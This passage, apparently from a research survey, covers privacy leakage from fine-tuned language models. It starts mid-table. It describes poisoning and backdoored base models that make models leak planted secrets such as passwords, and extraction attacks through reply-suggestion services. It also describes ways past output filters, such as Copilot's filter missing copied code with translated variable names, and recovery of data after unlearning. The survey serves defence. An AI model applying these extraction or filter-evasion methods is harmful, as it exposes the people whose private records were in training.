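| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2.22% | 4.47% | 4.52% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.30% | 8.44% | 0.22% | 2.59% |

The planted data leaked more in all eight cases, although about 49 per cent of the supplier's instruction data was used for the backdoor. In four cases, the backdoored model leaked less than a clean base model fine-tuned on the same data.

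These rates are far below 76.3 per cent, but the conditions were less favourable to the supplier. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three passes, not five. In the earlier test of training length, the average match was 18.1 per cent after three passes and 44.2 per cent after five. They also allowed about 40,000 replies in total, while the supplier in the original study could draw up to 100,000 with just 50 opening words. The planted questions came from the same dataset as the targets, which helped the contributor. The comparison does not establish which attack is stronger in general, but it shows that a company has to defend against both.

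Leaving users' questions out of the loss is easy and reduces both kinds of leakage, so it is a sensible default when the model does not need to learn to write questions. It does not protect secrets in the answers, which need other defences. LoRA and fewer training passes may help against some suppliers, but a company cannot know in advance which attack it faces.

Differentially private fine-tuning still limits what a malicious supplier can learn, but a company using an untrusted base model should choose ε as if the attacker could extract nearly all the information that ε allows. In these studies, models fine-tuned on small datasets lost a lot of accuracy even at weak privacy settings, so a company with only a few thousand records may do better to leave the most sensitive ones out of training.

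## Controls on a trained model: access, output filters and editing

Once a model has memorised a secret, a company can restrict what users send and see, block some of the output, or alter the model to remove the secret. The reply-suggestion study tested access limits and ways of choosing replies against a poisoning attacker. The studies of output filters, unlearning and model editing in this section did not include a poisoning attacker, so they show only how these controls handle memorisation without poisoning.

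### Restricting what users can send and see

In the reply-suggestion study, customers of the service could send only complete messages and saw three suggested replies. An attacker with direct access to the model could also write the beginning of the reply and see token probabilities. The attacker compared these probabilities with the base model's and followed the tokens that fine-tuning had made much more likely. This can expose a secret that the model would rarely write by itself.

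The table shows how many of 100 email names Jayaraman and colleagues recovered from poisoned models when each name occurred ten times in the data.

| Model | Service, 1 query | Direct access, 1 query | Service, 20 queries | Direct access, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 32 |
| Bert2Bert | 4 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

With one query, the service leaked at least two thirds fewer names than direct access did, but with 20 queries it leaked only about a third fewer.

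The restriction seems to work much better without poisoning. In a separate test on GPT-2, the attacker used the words that normally come before an email name. These words recovered about 15 names in 20 queries when placed at the start of the reply, which requires direct access, but only about one when placed in the message, which is all the service allows. The paper does not state whether this model was poisoned, but the low figure suggests that it was not. If so, poisoning raised leakage through the service from about one name to 22, more than cancelling the benefit of the restriction.

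Poisoning also makes query limits less effective. A limit of 100 queries a day would have spread the 1,000-query attack on the unpoisoned GPT-2 over ten days. The attacker who poisoned the model recovered almost as many passwords through the service with only 20 messages, and any limit low enough to prevent that would be intolerable to ordinary users.

Query limits are more useful against the theft of a whole dataset. Furukawa and Oprea collected about 40,000 replies in their main experiments, and collecting ten times as many roughly tripled the share of questions they recovered from one model. An attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, but this costs more and gives the company more chances to notice.

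Withholding probabilities and losses blocks attacks that rank candidates. The *Truth Serum* attacker needs the model's loss on all one million possible values of a six-digit number. Sampling text instead works poorly, because a value with a probability of one in a million appears on average only once in a million replies. But poisoning can also make a secret likely enough to appear in the text. Al Mamun and colleagues raised the probability of many secrets above 50 per cent, so an attacker can recover them from a few completions without the losses.

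Releasing only some of the probabilities gives partial protection. Showing only the five highest roughly halved the success of the attack that used Wen and colleagues' altered base model. Quantising the finished model to 4 bits (storing its parameters with less precision) cut the attack's success by more than four fifths, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* overstates the case when it describes this kind of attack as robust to quantisation. It also describes the attack as robust to watermarking.

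### Choosing which replies to show

Leakage also depends on the decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods on the same poisoned models:

- Beam search produces three replies that often differ by only a word or two, so they tend to contain the same secrets.
- Group beam search divides the replies into groups and pushes the groups apart, which makes the suggestions more varied.
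- Random sampling, in this study, drew each token from the 50 most probable at most, and only from those that together made up 93 per cent of the probability.

The table gives the number of passwords recovered out of 100, each of which occurred ten times in the training data.

| Model | Beam search, 20 queries | Random sampling, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 37 |
| Bert2Bert | 18 | 41 |

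With a single query, beam search revealed 4 passwords, compared with about 10 for random sampling. Group beam search revealed more passwords on average than ordinary beam search.

Beam search also returns the same replies whenever a user repeats a message, so the attacker has to reword the request to learn anything new.

The disadvantage of beam search is that its three suggestions can be nearly identical, which leaves the user little to choose from. Jayaraman and colleagues describe randomly sampled replies as natural and less likely to resemble one another, but they did not measure how useful people found the replies from each method. Beam search also does not stop an attacker with direct access to the model, who can ignore the service's decoding method and work from the model's probabilities.

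A service that suggests replies to messages is safer if the model only ranks a fixed list of replies that the company has already checked. The service can then output a password only if the list contains one. Jayaraman and colleagues mention this design as an established alternative, but note that it limits how well the replies suit the message. The design would not work for a chatbot or a writing assistant, which has to compose new text.

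### Filtering the output

An output filter inspects text before the user sees it. One type looks for known formats, such as nine digits in a row or an @ sign followed by a domain name. It has much the same weaknesses as a scrubber that uses fixed rules, but the company can update it without retraining the model.

Jayaraman and colleagues argue against blocking requests that contain words such as "password", because people use them in ordinary messages. That objection applies less to a filter on replies. The poisoned models often listed several passwords in one reply, each after the same word, and an honest user would rarely want such a reply. A filter that blocked these lists might have stopped much of the leakage, though the researchers did not test one. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant examples with one password per reply, or with different wording.

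The second type of filter blocks text that appears in the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a strict version called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

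The list uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that was not stored. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, the list took up 1.6 gigabytes with only repeated sequences and would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes with every sequence. The researchers found that MemFree did not harm the model's performance on other tasks.

Researchers tested the MemFree output filter on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using the first 50 tokens of training passages as prompts. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals at every model size. But some remained close copies, because the model changed about one token in ten and otherwise reproduced the original. The changes could include a misspelled word, different spacing or "&" for "and". Many of these close copies were lists of numbers, which is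 worrying for account numbers and codes. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

GitHub Copilot's filter, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, had the same weakness. When a prompt used French variable names, Copilot reproduced a well-known function with the names translated, and the filter let it through. Copilot's output also passed the filter without such prompts when it differed slightly from the original in capitalisation or spacing.

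Short secrets are harder for these filters to catch. A password is far shorter than 150 characters and often shorter than ten tokens. In the reply-suggestion attack, the model wrote passwords one after another in combinations that never occurred in the training data. A ten-token sequence containing a password and the text around it would therefore usually be new, and MemFree would allow it. Checking three-token sequences would catch more passwords but also block many ordinary phrases. MemFree's experiments also covered only sequences that occurred at least ten times. A company with a small fine-tuning dataset could easily store every sequence, but many passwords would still be shorter than the sequences being checked.

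A filter that tolerates small differences catches more copies, but it still misses those that differ by more than its cut-off. Cooper and colleagues set a limit of five edits and found that differences in punctuation and formatting put some clearly memorised passages outside it. Safeguards on commercial products also have gaps. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long, nearly exact passages from four commercial models released in 2025, using only the text the models returned. Famous books are repeated far more often than most private records, so those results are weak evidence of how often a password would leak.

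Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter built from private data can also leak that data, because attackers can infer it from what the filter blocks.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain records. The reliable way is to retrain without them, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Most methods instead train the existing model a little further. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the records to be forgotten. This can damage the model's other abilities, so many versions also train on other records to preserve them.

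A company can make a model unlearn only the data it can identify. If it discovers planted records after training, it could try to remove their influence, but the real passwords might remain in the model.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning methods remove a secret or only hide it. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until both could reproduce all of these details, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them.

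After unlearning with one form of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. Unlearning had made the correct characters the least likely choices, so the researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of the postcode information by picking the least likely letter or digit at each position. This did not work on a model retrained without the records, so the unlearned model must have kept a trace of them.

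The researchers scored the share of characters that were wrong, so the 97 per cent figure means that nearly all the characters were right, not that 97 of 100 people lost their privacy. The test covered only five people's postcodes, with four questions about each.

Training the model to refuse also left information behind. Afterwards, the model gave the wrong blood type 85 per cent of the time when asked normally, but the error rate fell to 10 per cent when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the eight valid blood types. Insurance numbers were better protected, with about a third of the digits still wrong. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent, resisted these simple methods better, but a wider search still came closer to the forgotten postcodes than random guessing.

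All these recovery methods need token probabilities, so withholding those probabilities would help, but other methods work on text alone or require further training. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning it on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails. They asked the model for the details directly, then with examples in the prompt, and then after fine-tuning the unlearned model on 50 examples. The table shows the percentage of details recovered when the company could identify only a fifth of the private records for unlearning. The last column shows how well the model answered questions about the news.

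| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO (trained to prefer a different answer) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU (changes internal representations) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Retrained without the private records | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

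All four methods appeared to work when tested only with direct questions. DPO failed when the prompt contained examples, which any user who can write free prompts could supply. Gradient ascent and NPO withstood such prompts but failed after brief fine-tuning. RMU came closest to the retrained model but removed most of the model's ability to answer questions about the news. Some of the other methods increased leakage, including one that replaced the private details with wrong ones and raised leakage under direct questioning to as much as 40.7 per cent.

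The retrained model's 13.1 per cent probably comes from guessing, since someone who knows a few Enron addresses can often work out others from people's names. Random passwords could not be guessed this way.

Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the model's final layers and left the memory in earlier ones. Intervening in several layers reduced recovery after fine-tuning to about 30 per cent and preserved much more of the model's usefulness than RMU did.

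An outsider can fine-tune a model only if the company releases its parameters or sells fine-tuning as a service. But the company might itself continue training the model on users' messages, including an attacker's. In the reply-suggestion case, an attacker could contribute new messages after the company had unlearned the old secrets. None of these studies tested whether training on those messages would restore the secrets, and in practice other users' messages would dilute the attacker's.

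Later fine-tuning can make private details easier to extract even if the new data contains no real private records. In *Sleeping Secrets*, one round of fine-tuning a model on its own output raised recovery of private details by 6 to 21 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for random pairings, which suggests that passwords are at less risk. It was also much weaker after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO). Chen and colleagues, however, found that NPO gave little protection against fine-tuning, perhaps because their fine-tuning data was not limited to the model's own output.

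*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to limit the fine detail in the representations a trained model uses to make predictions. This substantially lowered the probability that the model would continue a training passage correctly, but that probability cannot show whether fine-tuning would restore the model's ability to reproduce the passage.

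### Editing the parts that carry personal data

Researchers can also find the parts of a network that produce personal data and disable them. Earlier methods edited individual neurons, which sometimes reduced leakage of one kind of data but increased leakage of another. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) instead edited connections between the rest of the network and its attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another.

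PATCH starts with 1,000 pieces of training text for each kind of personal data and makes a second version of each text with a different value, such as another person's name. It compares the model's internal activity on the two versions to score how much each connection contributes to predicting the right value. It then selects the top 1 or 5 per cent of connections for each kind of data and sets those that appear in every selection to zero or to their average value.

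Hughes and colleagues tested this on six models with 117 million to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on European court cases. The personal data were names, places, and nationalities or ethnic groups. The attacker sent 10,000 empty prompts, and the researchers ignored any personal data that the base model also produced. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

| Defence | Personal data leaked | Perplexity |
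|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 9.1 |
| Neuron editing | 7.1% | Within 1 point of no defence |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 5.4% | 12.0 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 2.0% | 15.0 |
| PATCH | About 1.8% | Within 1 point of no defence |

PATCH reduced leakage about as much as strong differential privacy in this test and harmed the model much less. The exact reduction is uncertain because the paper's results section reports 80 to 86 per cent, while its abstract gives a maximum of 65 per cent. PATCH also provides no mathematical limit on leakage, so a better attack might recover more.

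Combining PATCH with differential privacy at ε = 8 reduced leakage from GPT-2 Large to about 1 per cent. However, about 80 per cent of the personal data the model still produced was real, compared with 42 per cent under differential privacy alone, so an attacker could trust the fewer details they would get more. The combination also weakens the formal guarantee, because PATCH uses the private data again and the calculated ε does not account for this. Hughes and colleagues recommend using separate data to find the connections when a company needs the guarantee to hold.

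The PATCH experiments did not test passwords or other random secrets, and did not try to restore the removed data by fine-tuning. Poisoning might also give a model another route to the same secrets, because PATCH finds connections by running ordinary text through the model, and a planted request could activate different ones. The company could search again using that request, but only if it knew what the attacker had planted.
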